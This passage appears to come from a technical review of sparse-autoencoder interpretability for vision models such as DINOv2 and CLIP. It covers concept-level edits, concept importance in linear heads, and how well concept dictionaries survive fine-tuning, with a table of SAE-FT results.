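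Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, used such entries to change a segmenter's predictions. They trained a linear head for ADE20K on a frozen DINOv2 and found an entry that responded to sand. They lowered this entry in every patch, added back what the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, and passed the result through the last layer and the head. The head then labelled the sand patches "earth, ground" and "water", while its labels for the rest of the picture hardly changed.

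This is stronger evidence than a heatmap because it changes a named cause and observes the effect on the downstream output. But Stevens and colleagues present examples and no success rate. Names can also mislead. One DINOv2 entry responded to pictures of Brazil and seemed to match a "Brazil" entry in CLIP, but they found that lamps activated it most.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a dictionary of 32,000 such concepts for DINOv2 in *Into the Rabbit Hull* and examined which ones different heads use. For a linear head, this can be calculated directly. If the features are approximately s · D, where s contains the concept activations and D contains the concept directions, a head with weights W computes approximately s · (DWᵀ). A concept's importance for a class is its average activation times its entry in DWᵀ. If "whiskers" has an average activation of 0.2 and a weight of 3 for "cat",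 it contributes 0.6 to the average "cat" score.

The heads relied on different concepts. The 50 most important concepts for segmentation all responded to object borders. Depth estimation used perspective lines, shadows and changes in fine texture. Classification used a wider range of concepts, and for many classes the top few included what Fel and colleagues call an "Elsewhere" concept. It is active everywhere except on the object, but only if the object is in the image. When they masked a rabbit, its "Elsewhere" concept disappeared from the background.

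These concepts undermine the usual reading of heatmaps. A heatmap of where the rabbit's "Elsewhere" concept is active covers the grass, so a developer would conclude that the classifier relies on grass, although the concept depends on the rabbit. Only masking the image reveals this dependence, which is a reason to use methods such as D-RISE that perturb the input.

The dictionary leaves up to 12% of the variation in the features unexplained. Fel and colleagues also found that its directions overlap more than the theory behind sparse autoencoders assumes. They suspect that DINOv2 places each patch among several typical examples, such as a rabbit among animals and brown among colours. If so, single directions would describe the patch imperfectly. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) looked for readable entries by counting how many closely matched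 a broad category. For DINOv2, fewer than one entry in a thousand passed the strictest threshold (479 out of 491,520), but only 6 random directions and none of the original features did.

### Whether the labels survive fine-tuning

A frozen backbone keeps its features, so one dictionary can be used for every head. Fine-tuning changes the features and may make the dictionary useless. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of fine-tuning by training an autoencoder on the original CLIP and applying it to versions fine-tuned on ImageNet (*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*).

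| Fine-tuning | Concepts kept | Variation unexplained | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 22% | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 19% | 128% | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Interpolation with the original weights | 43% | 65% | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| Penalty on any change in features | 67% | 23% | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| Their method, SAE-FT | 78% | 25% | 82.9% | 64.6% |

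After full fine-tuning, the old dictionary reconstructs the features worse than a vector of zeros would. Interpolation raises accuracy on shifted images well above the original model's but keeps less than half of the concepts. A model can therefore become more robust to such shifts while becoming harder to interpret with the old dictionary.

SAE-FT adds two penalties to the usual loss. The first, ‖Δr − W_dec Δs‖², where Δr is the change in a feature vector and Δs the change in its concept activations, penalises changes that the autoencoder's dictionary cannot express. The second penalises activating any concept that was inactive for that image before fine-tuning. Because this autoencoder always keeps a fixed number of concepts active, the original ones tend to stay active, and fine-tuning mainly changes their strengths. In one example, the original CLIP misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner.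 After SAE-FT, the "schooner" concept was still active, but "pirate ship" was stronger, and the model classified the image correctly.

The 78% somewhat overstates the method's success, because training penalises departures from the same dictionary that is used to measure them. On ImageNet and its shifted versions, models trained with the simpler penalty on any change are almost as accurate as those trained with SAE-FT. SAE-FT has a larger advantage on wildlife photographs from new camera locations (a score of 38.1 against 34.7), where the original CLIP does badly and has to change more.

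A fine-tuned model that keeps few of CLIP's concepts may still be interpretable. A new autoencoder might describe its features just as well, but someone would have to train one and name its entries for every fine-tuned model. Morelli and colleagues tested only classifiers, so it is unknown how many of CLIP's concepts would remain after training the whole backbone for detection or segmentation.
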